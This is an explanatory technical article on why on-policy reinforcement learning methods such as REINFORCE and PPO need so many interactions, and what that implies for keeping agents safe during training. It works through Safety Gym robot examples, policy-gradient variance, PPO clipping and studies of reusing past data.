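# Why on-policy reinforcement learning needs so many interactions, and what that means for safety during training

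## Reinforcement learning, on-policy training and the two kinds of safety

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds, and a numerical score called the reward measures how well the agent is doing. Over many attempts, the agent shifts toward actions that bring more reward. This approach suits problems where good behavior is easier to judge than to write down as instructions. Engineers have applied it to board games, robot control and, more recently, large language models.

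A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. Until it has learned which actions do harm, it will take some of them, and the longer it needs to learn, the more of them it is likely to take. The problem is worst for on-policy methods, which need a very large number of attempts because they learn only from the agent's latest behavior and discard nearly all older experience. Researchers like these methods because they are stable and comparatively simple.

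### A robot, a goal and some hazards

A robot from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks for measuring progress toward agents that respect safety constraints while they train, can illustrate the basic terms. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the suite in detail. The robot, called "Car", has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. In the "Goal" task, it must drive to a marked circle on the floor and should stay out of other circles, which are hazards. The hazards have no physical presence, so the robot can drive straight across them.

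The state is the situation the robot is in, which it knows through sensor readings: its own motion, and the direction and distance of the goal and the hazards. An action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1 that drives the wheels. One action together with the environment's response makes one interaction, or step, and researchers count data in these steps. The robot earns reward for moving toward the goal and more for reaching it, whereupon a new goal appears somewhere else. After 1,000 steps the episode ends, and the simulator shuffles the layout before the next one begins, so a memorized route is of no use. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. (Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Nothing in the safety argument depends on it.)

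The policy is the rule that picks the actions. It is a function $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and in modern work it is nearly always a neural network. The probabilities let the agent explore, meaning that it tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict. It has to do this while learning, because an agent that always took the same action in a given state would never discover that another works better.

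In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, the Car robot drives for 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, and then the algorithm updates the network. This cycle repeats until the total reaches 10 million steps, which takes about 333 updates. Each update produces a different policy, so about 333 policies control the robot in turn during training, but only the last is kept for deployment.

The same terms apply to language models. The policy is the model, an action is the next piece of text, and an episode is a complete answer or task.

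### Two ways to divide the methods

Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in what they learn and in which data they can learn from. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a 2018 introduction to the kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms, treats the first difference as one of the most important. A model-based method has, or builds, a model that predicts how the environment will respond, such as where a robot will be next and what reward it will get if it turns both wheels forward. The agent can then use the model to plan or to practice on imagined experience. A model-free method builds no such model and learns from outcomes alone which actions tend to bring reward. Model-based learning can need much less data when it works, but the agent can also learn to exploit the model's errors, so that it does well in the model and badly, sometimes terribly, in the real environment.

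The other difference is where the data comes from. An on-policy method updates the current policy using only steps that the current policy (or one very close to it) has just taken. An off-policy method can also learn from steps taken by older versions of the policy or by a different controller, such as a human driver. By the robot's 200th update, an on-policy method has discarded the data from the first 199 rounds of driving, while an off-policy method may still be using all of it.

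Four examples cover most of the resulting combinations. REINFORCE, the oldest, makes actions more probable in proportion to the return that followed them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) refines that idea by limiting how far one update can move the policy. Both are model-free and on-policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is model-free and off-policy. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains a second network on them to estimate the return from each action. World-model methods learn a simulator of the environment and train the policy partly or wholly inside it.

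| | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-free** | REINFORCE, PPO | SAC |
| **Model-based** | few well-known methods | world-model methods |

World models sit on the right in the bottom row because a method that learns a model has little reason to discard old data. A record of what the floor and the wheels did after a given action stays true whichever policy chose the action. The policy may still train by an on-policy rule inside the learned model, where each step requires only computation and no real robot moves.

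The usual reason for staying in the top left cell, despite the waste, is stability. OpenAI says that methods like PPO optimize directly for what the designer wants, whereas methods that learn action values do so indirectly and have more ways to fail. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, describes the best-known failure, the "deadly triad". When a method combines off-policy data, neural-network estimates and targets built from its own earlier estimates, the values can diverge and destabilize training. The survey classes REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO widely used on language models) as on-policy.

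The columns of the grid are the ends of a spectrum. Plain REINFORCE uses a batch of data for one update and discards it. PPO makes several passes over each batch, and after the first pass the policy it is adjusting already differs slightly from the one that collected the data, which is why Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls it only approximately on-policy. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews several PPO variants that reuse older data, including GePPO, which draws on a window of recent updates, and another that keeps a rolling buffer of past trajectories. SAC, which keeps a large store of old steps, is well toward the off-policy end. "On-policy" is therefore best read as describing how quickly a method's data goes out of date, with PPO's data lasting for one batch and little longer.

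### Adding a limit on cost

Nothing said so far keeps the robot out of the hazards. The reward pays for reaching goals, and if the shortest path crosses a hazard, an agent trained on reward alone will learn to take it. The standard remedy is to give the robot a further signal, the cost, which is 1 on any step spent doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise, and to put a ceiling on it. A problem stated this way is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. With $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

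$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most $d$. The designer chooses this limit. Ray and colleagues set it at 25, so the robot may spend on average 25 of its 1,000 steps, or 2.5 percent, inside hazards.

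The constraint applies only to an average, so a policy that avoids hazards in half its episodes and spends 50 steps per episode in hazards in the other half satisfies it exactly. Stricter versions cap the probability of a bad episode, cap the mean cost over the worst few percent of episodes, or require every state to be safe. Most of the literature still uses the average form.

A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, but it is hard to choose the right penalty. Suppose that reaching a goal is worth 1 point, and that a shortcut through a hazard takes 20 steps and gains the robot one extra goal. With a penalty of $p$ per unsafe step, the shortcut raises the robot's score whenever $20p < 1$, or $p < 0.05$. But the designer doesn't know in advance how long the shortcuts will be or how much they will gain, so can't calculate which penalty corresponds to "at most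 25 unsafe steps". If the penalty is too low, the robot drives through hazards, and if it is too high, the clumsy first attempts at driving all score so badly that standing still on a clear patch of floor seems best, and the robot never learns the task. Ray and colleagues make this argument in general terms, and add that even a well-chosen fixed penalty does not address the requirement to be safe during training.

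Ray and colleagues also argue that more return is always better, whereas a safety requirement can usually be met, after which reducing the cost further has no useful effect. A limit expresses this in a way that a penalty doesn't. Separate costs may also be easier to reuse, since "do not strike a person" means the same whether the robot is stacking boxes or sweeping floors. Someone still has to write the cost function, and can get it wrong just as designers get reward functions wrong. Ray and colleagues accept that a CMDP does not remove this problem, but they reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human judgments can learn costs as well. That seems fair, though it does little to reduce the difficulty.

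*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls a policy "tempting" if it has a higher return than the best policy that keeps to the limit. Tempting policies make these problems hard. If a task has none, ordinary reward maximization will find the safe optimum. The robot's task has many, so a learning algorithm that moves toward higher return is always at risk of moving toward one of them.

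### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

The CMDP formula describes the policy that training is supposed to find, but not the policies that come before it. Because of this gap, the term "safe reinforcement learning" has come to cover two different goals.

Xu and colleagues distinguish deployed-policy safety, which they call safe deployment, from training-time safety, which they and most others call safe exploration. Let $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_K$ be the policies that a training run passes through, one per update. Deployed-policy safety requires the expected cost to be within the limit only for the final policy, $\pi_K$. Training-time safety requires it for every $\pi_k$, which for the Car robot means about 333 constraints instead of one.

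A hypothetical example shows how much the two kinds of safety can differ. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, and the first 200 policies average 60 while the remaining 133 average 20. The final policy is within the limit, so a paper reporting its performance could correctly call it safe. But each of the first 200 policies controlled the robot for 30 episodes, so the robot spent 200 × 30 × 60 = 360,000 steps inside hazards before the first compliant policy, which would be unacceptable if the circles on the floor marked a real danger such as the edge of a stairwell.

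Under these definitions, safe training guarantees a safe final policy, because if every policy in a run keeps to the limit, so does the last one. In practice, the final policy can still be unsafe if something else, such as a supervisor ready to brake the robot, prevented accidents during training and is absent at deployment.

Safety during training can also be defined more or less strictly. The version above still allows each policy some unsafe steps. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, require that no intermediate policy commit a violation at any step. For a robot that might injure someone, this stricter definition is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "safe".

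Authors often conflate the two goals, as Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) point out in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*. They use "safe convergence" for the goal that concerns only the final policy, and say that much of the literature has focused on safe exploration. Xu and colleagues say the opposite, that safe exploration is harder and has attracted less work. Both may be right if the first statement is about motivation and the second about method. Papers tend to open with robots and cars that must not crash while learning, but *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy. Judging safety during training requires a separate measure, such as the cost rate, which averages cost over the whole run.

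The omission does no harm in much research. When all the training happens in a simulator, the 360,000 steps in the example above injure no one, even if some are unsafe. Milosevic and colleagues therefore regard safe convergence as the better description of simulator training, and of fine-tuning that adjusts a model's behavior to human wishes. Safety Gym is also a simulator, so the hazards in its experiments represent real-world dangers.

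The case for training-time safety therefore depends on some training happening in the real world. Yang and colleagues argue that accurate simulators are rare for robots and vehicles, because the physics is complicated and data for any particular task is scarce. They add that a policy trained in simulation faces the same safety problem once it continues to learn on the real machine. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names sample efficiency and safety as two fundamental barriers to training a policy during deployment. On a real robot the two are hard to separate, because every extra training step a method needs is another step in which a partly trained policy controls the robot.

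## Why on-policy methods need fresh data for every update

On-policy methods run the current policy and use the resulting episodes to estimate how to change the network's weights. The estimate holds only for the policy that produced those episodes, so each update requires new ones. Training also needs more data because the estimates are noisy, rewards may be rare, and each update can safely change the policy only a little.

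### The policy gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the policy network, $\tau$ for a complete episode and $R(\tau)$ for its return. If $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy produces episode $\tau$, then the agent's task is to maximize the expected return

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ contains one number per weight, which gives the rate at which $J$ rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight a little in proportion to its number improves the policy. But the sum runs over every possible episode, which is far too many to list, and its gradient, $\sum_\tau R(\tau)\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$, is not an average that an agent could estimate by acting. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard solution. Since $\nabla_\theta p_\theta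 = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

and an agent can estimate an expectation of this kind by running the policy many times and averaging.

One more step makes the formula usable. The probability of an episode is a long product. It contains the probability of the starting state and, for each step, the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. The others have a gradient of zero, which leaves

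$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The formula contains no term for the environment's physics, which makes model-free learning possible. The Car robot's update requires only the probabilities of its actions, which its network computes, and the return it received. The same formula works for a language model, where the next state is the text so far plus one more token.

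The subscript on the expectation means that the average is over episodes from the policy with the current weights $\theta$. Once an update changes $\theta$, the formula therefore requires episodes from a different policy.

### One REINFORCE update

REINFORCE replaces the expectation with the average over a batch of $n$ episodes and moves the weights along it, scaled by a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}).$$

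In a task with a single decision, for example, a policy might pull either lever A, which gives a reward of 1, or lever B, which gives a reward of 0. The policy has one weight, the logit $\theta$, and pulls A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B. An episode therefore adds $1 \times (1-p)$ to the sum if the policy pulls A and $0 \times (-p) = 0$ if it pulls B.

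Suppose $p = 0.01$, so the logit $\theta$ is about −4.60, and the agent plays 30 episodes and succeeds in one. The estimated gradient is 0.99/30 = 0.033. With a learning rate of 1, the logit rises to −4.56 and the probability of choosing the rewarded lever goes from 1 percent to 1.03 percent. The agent then discards the 30 episodes and plays 30 more with its slightly better policy.

### Baselines and advantages

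In a longer episode, REINFORCE multiplies the term for every action by the return of the whole episode, so an action at step 900 gets credit for reward that the robot earned at step 10. Leaving out the earlier rewards does not change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

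Any quantity fixed before the agent chose its action therefore contributes zero on average when multiplied by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Past rewards add only noise, so the algorithm can drop them.

The same identity permits the algorithm to subtract from the remaining return any number that depends only on the state. This number is the baseline. The usual choice is the value $V(s)$, the average return that the policy obtains from state $s$ onward. After the subtraction, each action's weight is an estimate of its advantage,

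$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. A positive advantage means that the action does better than what the policy usually does there.

An example from Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling*, shows how much a baseline can matter, though they offer it for a different purpose. In one state, the policy chooses with equal probability between two actions, worth 20 and 15. Suppose that in ten visits to the state, the agent picks the better action four times and the worse one six times. The better action has a total weight of 4 × 20 = 80 and the worse one 6 × 15 = 90, so the update makes the better action less likely. The agent will pick the better action four times or fewer in about 38 percent of sets of ten visits.

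The numbers 20 and 15, which Corrado and Hanna call advantages, behave like returns without a baseline, because true advantages would average to zero under the policy. Subtracting their average, 17.5, gives the actions weights of +2.5 and −2.5. Every visit then makes either the better action more likely or the worse one less likely, so the uneven split does no harm.

Real tasks do not become this easy, because nobody knows the true $V$. PPO and similar methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate it from the same data. The critic also lets the agent judge an action without waiting for the end of the episode. If the critic predicted a return of 10 before the action, and the action brought a reward of 1 and a state with a predicted return of 11, the action turned out 2 better than expected (ignoring the discount). In symbols this surprise is

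$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A single $\delta_t$ has little noise, but any error in the critic affects it. The full return minus the baseline does not depend on the critic being accurate, but it includes the randomness of everything that happened afterward. Generalized advantage estimation, which most versions of PPO use, mixes the two by adding the current and later surprises with shrinking weights: $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ keeps only the first surprise, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the full return minus the baseline. With the common values $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a surprise 50 steps later gets about 5 percent of the weight of the first.

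### Noisy estimates and rare rewards

The lever task is simple enough to calculate the noise exactly. One episode's estimate of the gradient is $1-p$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $p(1-p)$, which is the true gradient, and its variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 - p^2(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)^3 .$$

Averaging over $n$ episodes divides the variance by $n$. The signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the mean divided by the standard deviation, is therefore

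$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)^3/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{np}{1-p}} .$$

At $p = 0.01$, reaching a ratio of 3 between the gradient and its typical error takes 9 × 99 = 891 episodes. This is a modest target, since the typical error is still a third of the gradient. The batch of 30 episodes had a ratio of 0.55. About 74 percent of such batches contain no success and leave the policy unchanged, while the batch with one success gave an estimate more than three times the true gradient.

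The second column of the table below gives the number of episodes needed for a ratio of 3 with plain REINFORCE. The third column gives the number needed when the algorithm subtracts the average return, $p$, as a baseline.

| Chance of success, $p$ | Without baseline | With baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 (no noise remains) |
| 0.1 | 81 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 891 | 873 |
| 0.001 | 8,991 | 8,973 |

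The baseline removes all the noise when the agent succeeds half the time, and almost none when it succeeds one time in a hundred. (A baseline of $1-p$ would remove the noise at every $p$, but only because there are two levers, so that a failure with one identifies the other as the one that pays. An agent that has never seen the reward has no grounds for choosing that baseline.)

Noisy estimates and rare rewards are therefore separate problems. Better baselines and critics can extract more information from the data when successes are common, but when successes are rare, most episodes contain little information to extract. A critic trained only on failures predicts failure everywhere, so every advantage is zero. Rewards quickly become rare when a task needs several correct decisions in a row. If a policy must make ten correct choices between two options and starts by guessing, it succeeds in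 one episode out of 1,024, and reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 takes about 9,200 episodes.

Designers can avoid rare rewards by rewarding progress, as the "Goal" task does, so that even a poor policy receives some reward. The returns are still noisy, because the return after a single action also depends on hundreds of later actions, each partly random, and on where the simulator happened to place the hazards.

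A batch also holds less information than its size suggests. The Car moves very little between steps, so neighboring steps are nearly identical, and its batch of 30,000 steps comes from only 30 layouts of the floor. Basnet (2026), in *Not All Transitions Matter*, tried to measure this redundancy by discarding a random quarter of the steps in each PPO batch, after computing the advantages but before updating the network. The reward matched that of standard PPO on five simulated tasks, and Basnet concludes that most of the steps carried nearly the same signal. That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because losing a quarter of the steps would raise the noise by only about 15 percent even if they were all independent, and that would be hard to see in a reward curve. The method also doesn't save any interactions, since the agent has to take the steps before it can discard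 them.

Corrado and Hanna reduce sampling noise by changing how the agent collects data. When each episode is sampled independently from the current policy, only more data will bring the mix of actions in the batch closer to the policy's probabilities. Their method, PROPS, collects data with a second policy that favors actions underrepresented in the batch so far. In the example with ten visits, an agent that had picked the better action four times and the worse one five times would deliberately pick the better one on its last visit. The resulting batch matches the current policy more closely than independent sampling from that policy usually does. On simulated robot tasks, this let the agent learn from fewer interactions. The agent must still collect new data as the policy changes.

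### Why each update must be small

Even with a perfect gradient, an agent would have to take small steps, because the gradient is the slope of $J$ at the current weights, and the slope may be different a short distance away. In reinforcement learning, the agent also needs small steps because changing the policy changes which states it visits. A Car that has learned to turn slightly more sharply will reach parts of the floor that its batch hardly covered, and the advantages in the batch provide little information about what to do there.

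A well-known inequality makes this precise. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* takes it as the starting point for a study of data reuse. For an old policy $\pi$ that collected the data and a new policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d,\,a \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\right] \;-\; \frac{2\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi', \pi)\big].$$

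Here $d$ is the distribution of states visited by the old policy, which collected the data, with later visits discounted. The fraction inside the first expectation is the importance ratio, an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two policies in a state, which is 0 if they give every action the same probability and 1 if they never choose the same action. $C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions.

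The first term is the predicted improvement, which the agent can estimate from the old data without taking any new steps. The second is a penalty for moving away from the policy that collected the data. It covers the worst case, in which the new policy reaches states where the old data is misleading. The new policy is certain to be better only if the first term is larger than the second.

This certainty requires very small policy changes. The average advantage in the first term cannot exceed $C$, so the right-hand side can be positive only if the average distance between the policies is below $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 0.005, or half a percentage point of probability. An algorithm that kept to this limit would need a vast number of updates, each with its own batch. Practical methods therefore take much larger steps than the inequality justifies and rely on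 the worst case being rare. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, limits a related measure of distance, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, to a value the user chooses.

In the lever task, small steps require many episodes even under a looser limit. Suppose no update may raise the probability of an action by more than a fifth of its current value, which is roughly what PPO allows with its usual setting. Going from $p = 0.01$ to above one half then takes 22 updates. If the agent collects enough episodes for a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 before each update, it needs about 5,100 episodes in all, nearly six times as many as for the first update alone. The first updates take hundreds of episodes each, and the last ones take about ten.

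### Why old data goes out of date

By its 200th update, the Car has driven 6 million steps, and that update uses only the latest 30,000. The older steps still describe the wheels and the floor correctly, but the return that follows an action has changed because it depends on what the policy does next. An early policy that lost control in tight gaps got poor returns whenever it steered toward one. A later policy that can drive through the gap would get good returns from the same turn, but the old data still records poor ones. Old data also over-represents the places the old policy visited and the actions it preferred.

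Importance ratios can correct for the difference in behavior, at least in principle. If an action is twice as probable under the new policy as under the old one, the old data contains it half as often as it should, and giving each occurrence a weight of 2 restores the balance. For whole episodes the weight is the product of the ratios at every step,

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

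and with these weights an average over old episodes has exactly the expectation that it would have under the new policy.

The correction fails because products of many factors become extreme. The average ratio at each step is 1, so the noise depends on the average of the squared ratio. Suppose that this is 1.05, which is what results if the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one prefers the first by 61 to 39. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight of an episode with 200 steps is

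$$1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000 .$$

Most of the old episodes then have weights close to zero, and a few have such large weights that one or two determine the result. By the usual measure of effective sample size, the agent would need about 17,000 old episodes to match a single fresh one. For the Car, whose episodes last 1,000 steps, it would need about $10^{21}$.

If an agent used old data without correcting it, its estimates would be steady but biased toward what suited an earlier policy. More of the same data would not remove that bias, which, as Corrado and Hanna note, is why on-policy algorithms discard their data after each update. Correcting the old data would remove the bias but make the estimates too noisy to be useful, so the agent needs new data.

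### How PPO uses each batch

PPO greatly reduces the noise by allowing a little of the bias. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a series of simplifications to the exact formula, which contains a product of ratios. PPO keeps only the ratio for the action in question and limits that ratio's effect. It also uses advantages for the old policy instead of the new one, because those are what the batch can supply.

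Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the importance ratio for the action at step $t$, with the policy that collected the batch in the denominator. PPO's objective, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest limit, where $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2. An action with an advantage of +2 starts with a ratio of 1, so its term in the objective is 2. As the network makes the action more probable, the term grows until the ratio reaches 1.2 and the term reaches 2.4. At a ratio of 1.3 the term is still 2.4, so its gradient is zero and it stops making the action more probable. For an action with a negative advantage,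 the term stops making the action less probable once the ratio falls below 0.8.

The minimum makes the clip one-sided. If the ratio of the good action has fallen to 0.7, perhaps because updates for similar states lowered it, the unclipped term is 1.4 and the clipped one is 1.6. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so the next step can raise the ratio again. Updates for other states can also push a ratio well past 1.2 after its own term has stopped contributing a gradient, so the clip discourages large changes but doesn't prevent them. Even if the clip kept every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the distance between the policies could be as large as 0.1, about 20 times what the inequality above could justify at $\gamma = 0.99$.

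One round of training goes as follows:

1. The current policy acts for a fixed number of steps. The program records the states, actions and rewards, along with the probability of each action.
2. The critic's predictions turn the rewards into advantage estimates.
3. The program shuffles the steps, splits them into small groups called minibatches, and changes both networks a little for each minibatch. It goes through the whole batch several times, usually between 3 and 20.
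4. The program discards the batch, and the updated policy starts collecting the next one.

In the first small change of each round, the old and new policies are identical, every ratio is 1, and PPO's gradient is an ordinary policy gradient. After that it becomes increasingly biased. Under standard assumptions (mainly that rewards are bounded and that the policy responds smoothly to its weights), Döring and colleagues prove that the bias grows at most in proportion to how far the weights have moved since the agent collected the batch. They then ask how many steps per batch are worthwhile. For an idealized PPO with exact gradients, $B$ batches and $K$ gradient steps on each, the smallest squared gradient along the way is at most

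$$\frac{2\Delta}{\eta B K} + \frac{(K-1)(2K-1)}{6}\,\eta^2 M^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\Delta$ is the initial distance from the best achievable return, and $M$ is a constant that reflects how fast the bias grows. (A small gradient means that the policy is close to a point where no small change improves it.) Using each batch for more steps shrinks the first term, which is the benefit of getting more progress out of the same data. But it increases the second term, which comes from the bias. Quadrupling a large $K$ divides the first term by 4 and multiplies the second by about 16. There is therefore a point beyond which another pass does harm, and beyond which only new data helps.

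To measure how much clipping contributes, Schulman and colleagues trained several versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each task. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped version with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and versions that penalized the KL divergence averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. The version that made the same passes over each batch without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, which is worse than the random policy. The average was negative because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, so the exact figure means little. But a method that sometimes ends up far below a random policy is not usable, and this one failed because it reused data without limiting how much the policy changed.

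### Mixing in older batches

PPO makes several passes over each batch but then discards it. The last few batches might still be useful, since the policies that collected them are only a few updates old. In *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, researchers in Milan tested this idea while changing little else. They started from well-tuned versions of PPO and trained them on six simulated robot tasks, with ten runs for each. Training lasted one million steps on every task except the four-legged Ant, which got three million. The versions that reused data kept the last 2, 4 or 8 batches and drew every minibatch equally from each of them. The researchers did not recompute the old advantage estimates, and they trained the critic only on the newest batch.

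A reuse version with a window of four batches has four times as much data, so it takes four times as many gradient steps per round. Any gain might come from the extra steps rather than the older data. To check, the researchers also ran ordinary PPO with two, four or eight times as many passes over its single batch. The table gives the average return at the end of training, with 95 percent confidence intervals, for the reuse version that compares each old action with the policy that took it.

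| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2430 ± 443 | 2530 ± 137 | 3640 ± 204 |
| PPO, 4 times the passes | 682 ± 138 | 1190 ± 442 | 2740 ± 266 |
| PPO, 8 times the passes | 392 ± 32 | 415 ± 317 | 1890 ± 236 |
| Last 2 batches | 3350 ± 556 | 3240 ± 94 | 3650 ± 227 |
| Last 4 batches | 3740 ± 546 | 3220 ± 192 | 3840 ± 254 |
| Last 8 batches | 3650 ± 426 | 2130 ± 195 | 3650 ± 481 |

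On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, tuned PPO collects 512 steps per batch and makes 20 passes over them. Making 80 passes over the same 512 steps reduced the final return from 2430 to 682. Spreading the same number of network updates over the four most recent batches raised it to 3740, so the improvement must come from the additional data. More passes did not hurt on HalfCheetah, where four times as many gave a return of 4840, against 4330 for ordinary PPO, although the intervals overlap widely. On most tasks, however, tuned PPO was already getting close to as much as it could from one batch.

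Larger windows gave little benefit or made performance worse. On the one-legged Hopper, a window of eight batches performed worse than ordinary PPO. The researchers suggest that several causes combined. The reuse version made 2,560 small changes per round where PPO made 320, and only 8 of the 64 steps in each minibatch came from the current policy. The advantage estimates for the oldest steps were also well out of date. When the researchers used larger minibatches to match PPO in both the number of changes per round and the number of fresh steps per minibatch, the decline on Hopper disappeared and the window of eight scored 2750.

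This is consistent with their theory, in which reusing old batches with old advantages adds another penalty to the policy improvement inequality. The penalty grows with the distance between the current policy and the older ones in the window, and the next update cannot reduce it because those policies are already fixed. In practice, older batches had a larger share of steps outside the clipping range before the round began, and such steps mostly stop contributing to the gradient. A second version of the method, which compares each action with the average of all the policies in the window, kept more of the old steps within the range, but neither version was consistently better.

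Reuse mostly improved final performance. It made learning faster by every measure only on Reacher, the simplest task, and on Ant, where the robot reached roughly the same final level sooner. For training on a real machine, better final performance is less useful than faster learning, because a robot that walks better after a million steps may still have stumbled as often early in training as it would have without reuse.

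The researchers also tried to save interactions directly by replacing some of the new data with old data. Before each round of updates, the agent collected only a half, a quarter or an eighth of the usual number of new steps, and old steps filled the rest of the batch. The total number of steps stayed the same, so the policy went through more rounds. On Walker2d, the final return fell from 2430 with ordinary PPO to 2300, 1420 and 686, respectively. At the smallest setting, each Walker2d batch had 64 new steps and 448 old ones, and the old steps could not make up for the missing new ones. On Hopper, where the full batch has 2,048 steps, half the usual amount of new data was enough, but smaller fractions failed. The researchers suspected that the critic had too little data because it learned only from the newest steps, but training it on the whole window did not help.

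## How much data on-policy methods need compared with the alternatives

Reusing the last few batches only slightly reduces the number of interactions PPO needs. Methods that keep all their data, or use it to fit a model of the environment, should reduce it much more. Researchers have proved how large the reduction is for one simple control problem, but the evidence for robots and other complicated systems comes from experiments.

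### A gap that can be proved

The linear quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control theory. The state is a list of $n$ numbers $x_t$, such as positions and speeds, and the action is a list of $d$ numbers $u_t$. The state changes by the rule

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t ,$$

where the matrix $A$ describes how the system moves by itself, $B$ describes how actions push it, and $w_t$ is random noise. The controller pays a cost that grows with the squares of the states and actions. The best long-run policy multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, $u_t = K x_t$. Anyone who knows $A$ and $B$ can calculate $K$ directly, but a learning agent has to find it from data.

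Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, first compared two estimators on the easier task of estimating a given controller's value function from one long run of $T$ steps. The model-based "plug-in" estimator fits the matrix that turns each state into the next, then calculates the values as if the fit were exact. The model-free estimator, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), estimates the values from the observed costs without fitting the dynamics. On a simple family of systems with $n$-dimensional states, the plug-in estimator's squared error shrinks at least as fast as $n^2/T$, while LSTD's shrinks no faster than $n^3/T$. LSTD therefore needs about $n$ times as many steps for the same accuracy, even though both estimators see the same kind of data.

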